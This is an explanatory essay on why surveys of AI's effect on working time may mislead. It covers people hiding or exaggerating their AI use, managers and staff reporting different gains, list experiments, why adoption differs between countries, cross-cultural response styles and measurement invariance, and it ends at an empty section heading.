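The best-known study of hidden AI use is about students. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, surveyed 338 of them in the winter of 2024–25. Existing estimates of AI use differed by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting, and the researchers wondered whether embarrassment was part of the reason. They asked the students how much they used AI and then how much their peers did, because people who won't admit to something will often say that their friends do it.

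In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas reports that about 60% of students said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The largest group said they used it on no more than one day a week, while the typical estimate for other students was four to five days. Accurate answers should roughly match, since the students and their peers are the same population. If 90% is right, a third of the students who use AI denied it.

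Imas thinks the true share of students who use AI is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops across his lecture hall. The researchers also asked a second group of students to explain the gap. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, these students mostly pointed to shame and to worries about seeming unable to do the work.

But the second group, like the first, was guessing about other people. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, notes that students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI. That probably accounts for some of the gap, because a classmate with ChatGPT on her screen is easier to notice than one without it. Only records of the students' computer use could show how much.

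Many courses forbid AI, whereas many employers want their staff to use it. Imas expects the bias to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, with workers claiming more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Asking workers about both their own use and their colleagues' would be an easy way to test this, although people who think they are better than average would produce the same pattern.

### What colleagues think of AI users

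Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard. The AI group expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. In another, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other employees, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

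The penalty depended on whether the person judging used AI. When 1,718 people played hiring managers, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it every day. Hiding AI use should therefore become less common as more people use it. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, such as writing personalised emails. The participants were judging strangers, and Reif told Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the effect might be weaker between people who already know each other.

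Other experiments have found a penalty for identical work:

- Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same code and varied only the description of how someone had written it. Engineers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.
- Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment with 961 US knowledge workers. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI. Atlassian sells software for teams.
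- Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports on experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of reports by employees who had not used AI and 24% of reports by those who had, without judging the quality of either.

The loss of trust in that last study also occurred in workplaces that encourage AI. An employee there has reason to praise AI in general but keep quiet about using it on any particular piece of work. She may therefore overstate her gains in a staff survey and hide her use of AI from the manager who reads her reports.

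Workers who don't tell their managers about using AI may still tell researchers. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) reports that 39% of workers surveyed said they had handed in AI-assisted work without mentioning it, and 30% said they had accepted praise for work that AI had largely produced. Most workplaces don't require people to disclose AI use, so many of these workers may not have thought they were hiding anything. The student study is more worrying for surveys because its evidence suggests that participants misled the researchers themselves.

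### Showing off to the boss

Exaggeration has had more press coverage than careful study. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them, and that they feel this pressure even when AI slows them down. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a related finding from a September 2026 survey by Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces. Of the 1,000 US workers surveyed, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. This was more likely where employers require AI use, or where workers feel that their performance rating depends on it.

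Some workers pretend to use AI when they don't. HR Dive reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 US professionals by the company Howdy.com, one in six said they did this at least sometimes. If they also pretend in surveys, their answers partly offset those of people who hide their use.

Visier's figure can't be used directly to correct reported time savings. Its respondents exaggerated how much they used AI or how good they were at it, which isn't the same as exaggerating hours saved. They also did so to people who could affect their careers, whereas answers to an online panel have no such effect. To see how much a similar habit would matter in a survey, suppose 48% of the US users in Bick and colleagues' survey, who reported saving an average of 2.4 hours a week, had each added an hour. The true average would then be about 1.9 hours, and the aggregate time saving in the US would fall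 from 2.3% to about 1.8%.

Exaggeration may also be declining. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a yearly survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software. The 2026 survey covered 2,037 US workers. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year, and the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%.

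Lichtenberg's explanation is that workers no longer need to fake a skill they now believe they have. In the same survey, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try, and half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. If he is right, some workers who once gave dishonest answers now give mistaken ones, which make estimates of time saved no more accurate. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that half of these workers were willing to report that AI had wasted their time.

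In WalkMe's survey, 45% of Gen Z workers admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. These admissions are also self-reports, so younger workers may exaggerate more, or they may just be less embarrassed to say so. This uncertainty affects any comparison of time savings between age groups.

The pressure to exaggerate is probably strongest when an employer runs the survey or might see the answers. This complicates the plan to check each worker's answers against her usage logs. If JetBrains had put names on its anonymous survey, it could have caught people who overstated their use of AI, but it would also have given them more reason to overstate the hours AI saved them.

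### Why do bosses report more than their staff?

Managers tend to report larger benefits from AI than the people who work for them. Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2026) reported in December that most ordinary workers don't agree. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), which covers 8,989 regular AI users, found that leaders and managers perceive more impact than white-collar staff who manage no one. According to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026), research by the workplace software maker Asana found the same divide, which nearly doubled in large organisations.

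This doesn't contradict the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who saw no effect of AI, because they were reporting on their firm's sales per employee, not their own time.

Bosses may have work that suits AI better, or they may use it more. BambooHR's *Redesigning Work* reports that senior executives spend nearly twice as much time a day with AI as employees who manage no one. If both groups save the same amount per hour of use, executives should save nearly twice as much, even if nobody exaggerates. Executives also get more support. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation* cites a survey published in January 2026 by Section, an AI training company, in which only 27% of non-managers had received AI training from their company and 32% had clear access to AI tools.

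Tom's Hardware's *Over 80 percent of companies report no productivity gains from AI* notes that the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. If they saved 0.6 hours per hour of use, the rate Bick and colleagues found, they would save 54 minutes a week, or about 11 minutes a day, which would be hard to notice. Executives may use AI more now, but one who used it for 1.5 hours a week and claimed to save an eight-hour day would need to save more than five hours per hour of use.

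Executives often chose the AI tools and defend them in public, so admitting that the tools save them no time would reflect badly on their own decision. Their staff have reasons to play down the savings. CIO Dive reports that more than half of the workers in WalkMe's survey said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time, and Visier's respondents most often named job losses as their top concern. Brian Solis (2026), a writer on business and technology, cites Section's finding that 68% of non-managers felt anxious about AI, against 26% of top executives. Workers who fear for their jobs may not want to admit how much of their work AI does. But the same fear leads people to exaggerate their AI skills to their bosses, so it is hard to predict whether it makes them overstate or understate the time they save.

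Executives may also misjudge the time AI saves more than staff do, because other people often do the checking. Suppose a director uses AI to write a ten-page brief in ten minutes that would have taken her two hours. She can truthfully report a large saving, but if five of her staff each spend half an hour working out what the brief means, the company has lost time overall. Staff may overlook real savings, because ten minutes saved on a busy afternoon are easy to forget. In BCG's survey, they reported the least guidance on what to do with the time AI freed up, and more than half didn't put it into more strategic work.

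Different work and better support probably explain much of the gap, since both are well documented and neither requires anyone to be wrong. But executives' low hours of use suggest that these factors don't explain all of it. To separate incentives from misjudgement, researchers would need to run a trial that timed managers and staff on the same tasks, then asked both anonymously how much time they had saved.

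### List experiments

A list experiment lets people tell the truth without revealing their own answer. Suppose researchers want to know how many AI users really believe that AI saved them at least two hours last week. Asked directly, 57% of the users in Bick and colleagues' survey said it had. The researchers take 2,000 AI users and randomly split them into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees four harmless statements:

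- I joined a meeting by video.
- I ate lunch at my desk.
- I worked at the weekend.
- I travelled to another city for work.

The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "AI saved me at least two hours". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, not which ones. If someone in the second group answers "three", nobody can tell whether the AI statement was one of them.

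Because chance decided who saw which list, the four harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups. Any difference in the averages must come from the fifth. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 2.25, then

2.25 − 1.80 = 0.45

so 45% of AI users believe they saved at least two hours. The direct question gave 57%, which means that 12% of users claimed a saving they didn't believe in.

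The price of this privacy is precision. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 54%. A direct question put to the same 2,000 people would be accurate to about two points. The list experiment would need more than 30,000 people to match that.

A list experiment also gives away anyone for whom all five statements are true, because she has to answer "five", so the list should include something that few people do. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that common remedies for social desirability bias can fail because they confuse respondents. A list experiment also removes only the part of the error that people know about. A worker who believes she saved two hours will count that statement as true even if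 she saved none.

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment to measure how many Vietnamese undergraduates cheat with chatbots. The main estimates of time saved at work, from the St. Louis Fed, the Census Bureau and Bick and colleagues, come from surveys that ask workers directly. Adding a list experiment to one of those surveys would show how much of the reported saving is deliberate exaggeration.

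### Do these pressures differ between countries?

There is very little evidence on whether hiding or exaggerating varies by country. The Visier, WalkMe and Howdy.com surveys and Atlassian's experiment covered only the US. The student studies, from Chicago and Vietnam, asked different questions in different ways, so they can't show whether students hide more in one country than in the other. The pressures probably differ between countries, because they seem to depend heavily on what managers reward and how many colleagues already use AI. But this is a guess based on differences between workplaces.

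Bick and colleagues put the aggregate time saving at 2.3% of work hours in the US and 1.0% in France. Hidden use alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Suppose a third of French AI users hid their use, as the student study implies if its higher figure is right, while no American did. If the hidden users saved as much time as the others, the true French figure would be 1.5%, which closes less than half of the gap. More than half of French users would have to be hiding their use to close all of it. Hidden use could easily reorder countries whose figures are close together, though.

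A list experiment in each country could show whether workers hide AI use more in some countries than in others, but only if the difference is large. With 3,000 respondents per country, about as many as Bick and colleagues had in early 2026, the share of workers hiding AI use would have to differ between two countries by roughly ten percentage points for researchers to distinguish the gap from chance.

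## Why do workers in some countries report larger gains?

US workers report that AI saves them more than twice as large a share of their work time as French workers do. Bick and colleagues asked the same questions in seven countries in 2025 and 2026. They put the aggregate time saving at 2.3% of work hours in the US, 1.8% in the UK and 1.0% in France. The average for the six European countries (the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands) is 1.4%.

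Most of the difference comes from how many workers use AI. In the US, 37.1% of workers had used it in the previous week, and they reported saving 6.1% of their hours, which averages to 2.3% across all workers (0.371 × 6.1%). Reported savings in the highest country exceed those in the lowest by 130% when averaged across all workers (2.3% of hours against 1.0%), but by only 27% among AI users (6.1% against 4.8%).

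If the 4.8% is for France, about 21% of French workers must have used AI in the previous week, since 0.21 × 4.8% = 1.0%. The table changes one part of the French result at a time.

| | Used AI last week | Saving per user | Aggregate time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 21% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| France with US savings per user | 21% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| France with US adoption | 37.1% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
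| US | 37.1% | 6.1% | 2.3% |

If French users actually save more than 4.8%, fewer French workers must be using AI, and adoption matters even more.

This makes the comparison between countries more trustworthy than the savings themselves. Workers can usually remember whether they used AI last week, even if they can't tell how long their work would have taken without it. Other sources also rank the countries in a similar order. Eurostat surveys firms about their use of AI, and in the five EU countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, the correlation between firms' and workers' adoption is 0.99. Five countries is a small sample, but the correlation is still 0.73 across 33 countries, using Eurostat's own figures for workers.

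The exact size of the gaps is less certain. Bick and colleagues' separate quarterly survey of US workers found an aggregate saving of 1.8% in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Their seven-country survey, run in the same two quarters, found 2.3% for the US across both rounds. The two surveys cover slightly different age groups, but the difference of about 0.3 points is still surprising, and it is more than half of the gap between the US and the UK.

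The remaining difference is in savings per user. Users tend to report larger savings in countries where more people use AI. This is unexpected, because where few people use AI, the users should mostly be those with the most to gain, so they should save more each. Americans also use AI more intensively. In early 2026 they spent 5.2% of all work hours using it, more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy.

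US workers report saving less time per hour of AI use than French workers do, about 0.44 hours compared with about 0.6. These figures are aggregate savings divided by hours of use, and they mix savings from both rounds with hours of use from the second. Heavy users may have moved on to tasks where AI helps less. Or the five-hour cap on answers may hide some of their savings, in which case the reported US lead is too small.

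### Why do more Americans use AI?

Countries have different mixes of jobs, and an accountant has more use for a chatbot than a waiter does. To find out how much this matters, Bick and colleagues used an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two averages into a part that comes from the mix of people and a part that comes from similar people behaving differently. Here is an invented example with two kinds of job:

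| | Share in office jobs | Office workers who use AI | Other workers who use AI | All workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Country B | 30% | 50% | 15% | 25.5% |

AI adoption is 14.5 percentage points lower in country B than in the US. If country B kept its own mix of jobs but its workers used AI at US rates, adoption would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%, compared with 40% in the US. The difference in job mix therefore accounts for 8 points, or 55% of the gap. The other 6.5 points arise because workers in country B use AI less than US workers in the same kind of job.

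Bick and colleagues' printed formula uses the US job mix instead of country B's in the second part. That would make the second part 7.5 points here, and the two parts would add up to 15.5. This is probably a notation error, and it doesn't affect the first part, which gives their main result.

The gap in AI adoption between the US and the European average is 10.9 percentage points. Bick and colleagues estimate that differences in occupation, industry, firm size, education, age and sex account for 6.1 points, or 55%, of the gap. Occupation, industry and firm size make up two thirds of that. The results vary widely by country. If Sweden had the same mix of workers and firms as the US, its adoption rate would be almost the same as the US rate, whereas the UK's would be even lower than it is now.

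Bick and colleagues then added whether each worker's employer encouraged her to use AI. Together with the mix of workers and firms, this accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in the UK. According to their conference slides, 48% of US workers get such encouragement, compared with 24% in France and Italy. Among workers whose employers gave them no AI tools or training, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, against 10% of those who weren't. As a rough calculation, if the share of a country's workers who are encouraged rose by 24 points, and each of them became 37 points more likely to use AI, adoption would rise by about nine points.

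Bick and colleagues say that encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. That can't be added to the 55%, since the total would exceed 100%. The two shares overlap, presumably because large firms and firms with many office jobs also encourage AI use more.

### Does encouragement make people use AI?

Bick and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The Brookings Institution's online summary of their paper is less careful and says that management practices drove most of the gap. A decomposition can only show that the calculated gap would nearly disappear if European countries matched the US in workers, firms and encouragement, and everything else stayed the same. If a French employer started encouraging AI use, adoption might rise by much less than the decomposition implies.

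Workers may start using AI before their employers encourage it, so that the encouragement results from the use. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, describes how workers can discover a tool, try it on their own tasks and spread it to colleagues before a manager notices and either approves or restricts it. Demirer also notes that Americans use AI more in their private lives, where no employer is involved (61%, against 43% to 55% in the European countries). The habit might spread from work to home, or equally from home to work.

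The same worker also reports both their employer's encouragement and their own AI use. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to remember an email from management about it than someone who ignored the email. This could help explain why encouragement predicts use so well. Demographics, occupation, industry and firm size together explain 16% to 19% of the variation in AI use between workers within a country. Adding the single question about encouragement raises this to between 42% and 47%. Workers whose employers promote AI may also exaggerate their use of it to look good.

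Another possibility is that good management causes both. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance and deals with poor performance, and workers at firms that do this used AI more. However, the link disappeared once they accounted for encouragement, tools and training. This counts against the idea that ambitious firms attract people who look for new tools themselves, but it doesn't rule out other, unmeasured differences between firms.

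By contrast, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) gives workers a larger role in adoption. It uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 randomly chosen workers face to face in 35 countries. Only 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. In jobs that AI could help with, workers were more likely to use it if they had a degree, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions. The size of the workplace made no difference. In countries where more people used computers and got training at work, AI use was more closely tied to whether AI could help with the job.

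Henseke's survey has a much better sample than a paid online panel, but it is older. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when fewer employers had probably formed a view on AI. Workers may have had more influence than employers then, and employers may have become more important by 2026.

Even if encouragement does cause adoption, that doesn't explain why European employers encourage AI less. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asks whether they are sensibly adapting to their countries' labour laws, regulations and skills, or are held back by poor information and resistance to change. If they are adapting, the gap may last as long as the laws do, but if they are held back, firms could close it by copying their competitors.

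Sadun also points out that surveys consistently show a US lead in AI use, but its size varies. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of US firms and 65% of German firms use AI. In official US and EU surveys in 2025, 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. The US rate is 20% higher than the German rate in the executive survey and 75% higher than the EU rate in the official surveys.

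A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question about encouragement. A company with offices in several countries could give every office the same tools, randomly choose which offices' managers actively promote AI, and compare usage logs, rather than workers' own reports, a few months later.

### Public-sector workers and rising expectations

In a survey of ten countries, South African public employees reported the most AI use and were the most positive about its effects. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) ran this survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* Around 80% of generative AI users said it had improved their productivity, and about 30% said it had increased what was expected of them.

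| | South Africa | US | Seven EU countries | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 845 | 950 | 568 | 999 |
| Have used generative AI at work | 84% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Employer has adopted AI | Just over 50% | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| Users who say AI has raised expectations | Over 50% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| Aged under 30 | 52% | 19% | 41% | 12% |

The 30% figure comes largely from South Africans, who make up a quarter of the sample but more than half of the people who reported rising expectations.

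The same people would plausibly report both higher productivity and higher expectations. If a clerk processes more files with AI, her manager may soon ask for more. More than 70% of South African users also said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with about 40% elsewhere. Esnaashari and colleagues worry that higher demands may absorb the time workers save.

The table doesn't fit well with the idea that employers drive adoption. British employers have adopted AI slightly more often than American ones and almost twice as often as those in the EU, yet British workers use it least. But formal adoption isn't the same as encouragement, and the sample is too unusual to support a firm conclusion. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, asked everyone in English and did not weight the answers. Only 59 respondents were in France.

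The South African sample is also much younger, and younger people use AI more. If people in each age group used generative AI at the survey's average rate for that group, 72% of the South Africans and 66% of the British would use it. So age accounts for about six points of the 29-point gap in use between the two samples. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the under-30s surveyed are South African, which raises that group's average.

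Another result suggests that some South African answers are too positive. Esnaashari and colleagues asked respondents which official guidelines on AI they had heard of. Nearly 30% of the South Africans said they knew of a framework that the British government wrote for its own staff, compared with only 8% of the British respondents. Esnaashari and colleagues suspect that social desirability bias inflated these answers. A general habit of saying yes would have the same effect, and either could also inflate what people say about their productivity.

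### Korea, Japan and the countries with little data

The Bank of Korea has run one of the most careful surveys outside Europe and North America. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, the Bank's Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. MLex's *Just over half of South Korean workers use generative AI* (2025) reports the Bank's finding that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for work, about twice the US figure of 26.5%.

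That comparison is misleading because the 51.8% includes everyone who had ever used AI for work, while the 26.5% seems to date from late 2024. In the week before the Korean survey, 37.4% of workers had used it, close to the 37.1% that Bick and colleagues found in the US. Korean users saved 3.8% of their time, which is 1.4% across all workers (0.374 × 3.8%), compared with 1.8% in the quarterly US survey for the same months.

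About as many people use AI in Korea as in the US, but each user reports saving less time, the opposite of the pattern in France. Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work* reports that the Bank put the resulting productivity gain at no more than 1.0%, close to its figure of 1.1% for the US.

The lower savings may come from differences in the questions rather than in the workers. Suh and Oh asked people how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks. For 10 of the 156 most common tasks, such as handling customer complaints, respondents reported losing time on average. The seven-country survey asked only about the whole week and gave respondents no way to report lost time.

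Another Korean poll shows how much the method can matter. According to *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026), the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked 3,000 employees and found a saving of 8.4 hours a week, or 17.8% of their working time. That is nearly five times the central bank's figure for Korean users, though the poll was published only seven months after the Bank finished its survey. Better tools can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the highest country figure for users was only 27% above the lowest, so the two Korean surveys disagree far more than the US and France do in one survey.

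A survey for Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, included Japan. The polling company YouGov questioned 80,936 workers in eight countries in May and June 2025. The share who used AI at work more than once a month ranged from 18% in Japan to 70% in Ireland. Germany (46%) was slightly ahead of the US (43%), although it was well behind the US in the seven-country survey. Indeed asked about "AI tools" in general, and workers in some countries may have counted more kinds of software than workers in others.

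The time savings in Indeed's survey are very hard to believe. In every country, between 81% and 96% of AI users said that AI saved them at least an hour a day, and in Ireland half of them said at least three hours. If those Irish users work eight-hour days and save that much every working day, they alone save 13% of all the hours Irish employees work. The answer options went straight from zero to "1-2 hours", so someone who saved 20 minutes had to report either nothing or at least an hour.

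Indeed's survey also found that workers whose employers encourage AI use it far more, by 28 percentage points in Ireland and 54 in Japan. This is weaker independent support for Bick and colleagues than it appears, because the result partly follows from how Indeed measured encouragement. It counted an employer as highly encouraging if the worker said that AI was "a core part of the company's operations", and people at such companies would be expected to use AI more anyway.

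Bick and colleagues, the Bank of Korea and Indeed surveyed no one in Africa or Latin America. Esnaashari and colleagues covered South Africa, but only its public sector. *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026) compared richer and poorer countries, but only three of the people in the comparison were born and working in the Global South. They reported saving 10.8 minutes per task, against 21.5 for those born and working elsewhere, and the paper warns against treating the difference as robust.

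Henseke cites Liu and Wang (2026), who used web traffic and Google searches, rather than workers' reports, to compare generative AI use around the world. They found more use in countries with younger people, better digital infrastructure and more fluent English. However, their data can't distinguish use for work from use for homework.

Field experiments can measure gains directly. Bick and colleagues describe one by Otis and colleagues (2024), who gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser raised revenue by 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well and reduced it by 10% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. Both groups got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which pieces of advice the entrepreneurs followed. A survey that asked only how much time the adviser had saved would have missed the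 losses.

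## Do people in different countries use answer scales differently?

Some of the enthusiasm that Esnaashari and colleagues found among South African public employees may come from how people there fill in questionnaires. A response style is a habit of using answer scales in the same way whatever the question. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes four main styles: agreeing (also called acquiescence), where people tend to accept any statement; disagreeing, where they tend to reject any statement; extreme, where they favour the ends of the scale; and middle, where they avoid the ends.

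Suppose three workers each save an hour a week with AI, and a survey asks how strongly they agree that AI makes them more productive. One ticks "agree" because she agrees with most things. Another ticks "strongly agree" because he rarely chooses anything milder, and the third ticks the midpoint because she dislikes taking sides. If any of these habits is more common in some countries, average answers will differ between countries even where AI helps people equally.

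### How large are the differences?

Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries found that people in Japan agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America, with France in between. Within Asia, people in China often chose the middle, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the opposite.

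National habits in using answer scales seem to carry over from one survey to the next. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison by Smith (2004) of seven international surveys, each covering at least 34 countries. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but the countries where people agreed most with the statements in one survey tended to be the same in the others, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.7. The paper also describes work by Johnson and colleagues (2005), who found that agreeing with both of two opposite statements was more common in countries with lower national income.

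Companies that survey workers and consumers have found similar patterns. *Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati, reports on a test by their company, Research Now, with 20,000 people in ten countries. Brazilians and Mexicans gave the most extreme answers and the Japanese the most middling. The research institute of the payroll company ADP compared how workers in many countries answered questions about their engagement at work. In its report, *Response Scales Across Countries* (Chumney and Hayes, 2021), the country scores for agreeing range from 0.35 to 0.78. Mexico had the most people who chose only the top two answers, and the United Arab Emirates the most who chose only the bottom two. Chumney and Hayes warn that without a correction, Mexico would always look like the happiest country. But a truly engaged worker would also choose only the top two answers, so part of Mexico's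 high score may be real.

Researchers disagree about how much longer scales help. Courtright and Pashupati found that scales with seven or ten points reduced people's tendency to agree with statements and to choose extreme or middle answers. In a later study by Harzing and 26 collaborators (2009), moving from five to seven points reduced extreme and middle answers but had very little effect on the tendency to agree. Asking people to rank options in order of preference removed all of these differences in how people answer, presumably because nobody can put every option at the top.

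### Same opinions, different results

Imagine two countries where 60% of workers truly think that AI makes them more productive. In country A, 5% of workers agree with any statement they read, and in country B, 25% do. If a is the share who agree with anything and p is the share who truly hold the opinion, then

share who agree = a + (1 − a) × p

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly think AI makes them more productive | 60% | 60% |
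| Agree with any statement | 5% | 25% |
| Agree that "AI makes me more productive" | 62% | 70% |
| Agree that "AI does not make me more productive" | 43% | 55% |

A survey that used only the positive statement would put country B eight points ahead. The false gap is larger for opinions that few people hold. If only 20% of people in each country truly thought AI made them more productive, the survey would show 24% in country A and 40% in country B.

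Nobody can truly agree with both the positive and the negative statement, so the shares agreeing with each should add up to 100%. They add up to 105% in country A and 125% in country B, and the excess is the share of people who agree with anything. Researchers can remove these people from country B's results to find the true share, (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%.

This only works if the two statements are opposites, and feelings often aren't. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Someone who says she is both excited and nervous may be answering honestly.

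This example deliberately uses a large difference between the two countries. Krosnick (1999), cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), put the effect of people's tendency to agree at around 10%. If 10% of people in one country agreed with anything and nobody in the other did, a true agreement rate of 60% would be measured as 64% in the first country.

Choosing extreme answers can also make people look keener on AI. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70% of workers lean towards thinking AI helps them and 30% lean the other way. On a five-point scale, workers in one country tick 4 or 2, which gives an average of 3.4. Workers in the other tick 5 or 1, which gives 3.8.

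When people tend to choose middle answers, their responses hide both enthusiasm and criticism. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the wording changed the size of the gap but not its direction. If two countries' results were closer than that, such effects could easily reverse their order.

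### Compared with whom?

People in different countries may also compare themselves with different groups. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Likert scales run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect. In their example, a man of 5 ft 9 in will feel tall in a country where the average man is 5 ft 8 in, while a man of 5 ft 11 in will feel short where the average is 6 ft. If a survey asked both men whether they were tall, the shorter one would give himself the higher score.

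Workers may judge the time AI saves them against what their colleagues save. A clerk who saves an hour a week may call that large if nobody else in her office uses AI, while a programmer who saves five may call that moderate because his colleagues save ten. This would make gains look larger than they are in countries where few people use AI, and hide part of the real lead of countries where more people do.

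Heine and colleagues supported their argument by comparing East Asians and North Americans. Experts on the two cultures agreed that East Asians give more weight to their group's goals, but this difference did not appear in questionnaire answers. When the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew.

A more recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, disputes how common the effect is. It compares national wealth with people's ratings of their own social status in two large international surveys. If people only compared themselves with their compatriots, average ratings should be about the same everywhere, but people in richer countries rated themselves higher. This is good evidence that people can compare themselves with foreigners when they judge wealth. It is less clear that they do so when they judge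 AI, since most workers probably have some idea of how rich other countries are but little idea of how much time AI saves workers there.

### When can researchers compare averages?

Measurement invariance is the property that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Researchers test it on scales with several questions, because the answers to one question can't show whether a difference comes from people's opinions or from how they answer. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying trait, such as a person's attitude to AI:

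answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the answer a person would give if the trait were zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point, and the error covers everything else. Researchers then check three things, in order:

1. **Same structure.** The same questions go together in every country, so that people seem to be thinking about the same subject.
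2. **Same loadings.** A one-point rise in the trait changes each answer by the same amount in every country.
3. **Same intercepts.** People with the same trait give the same answer on average, whatever country they live in.

The table shows invented answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Intercept | Loading | Answer if attitude is 5 | Answer if attitude is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
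| Country B | 3 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Country C | 2 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

A and B have the same loading, so a two-point difference in attitude shows up as 1.2 points in both. Researchers could check whether attitude is linked to, say, age in the same way in A and B. But they couldn't compare the averages, because people in B answer one point higher than people in A with the same attitude. Averages are comparable only if the intercepts match too. In C, the same difference in attitude produces a larger difference in answers than in the other countries, so even differences between people can't be compared directly.

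This test can miss a habit that raises every answer by the same amount. Suppose people in country B answer every question 0.6 points higher out of politeness, so all the intercepts rise together. If a one-point more positive attitude would also raise each answer by 0.6 points, the data look exactly as they would if everyone in country B had that attitude, and the scale passes. The test does catch habits that affect some questions more than others. To detect a general habit of agreeing, researchers need some statements where agreeing indicates a less positive attitude.

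*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) notes that measures of political values in large international surveys have repeatedly failed formal tests of equal intercepts, which check whether people with the same views give the same answers, on average, in different countries. One of these tests covered views on democracy in sixty countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of AI attitudes in 24 country samples, acknowledges that its own checks can't establish that the questions mean the same in every language.

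### Do AI scales pass?

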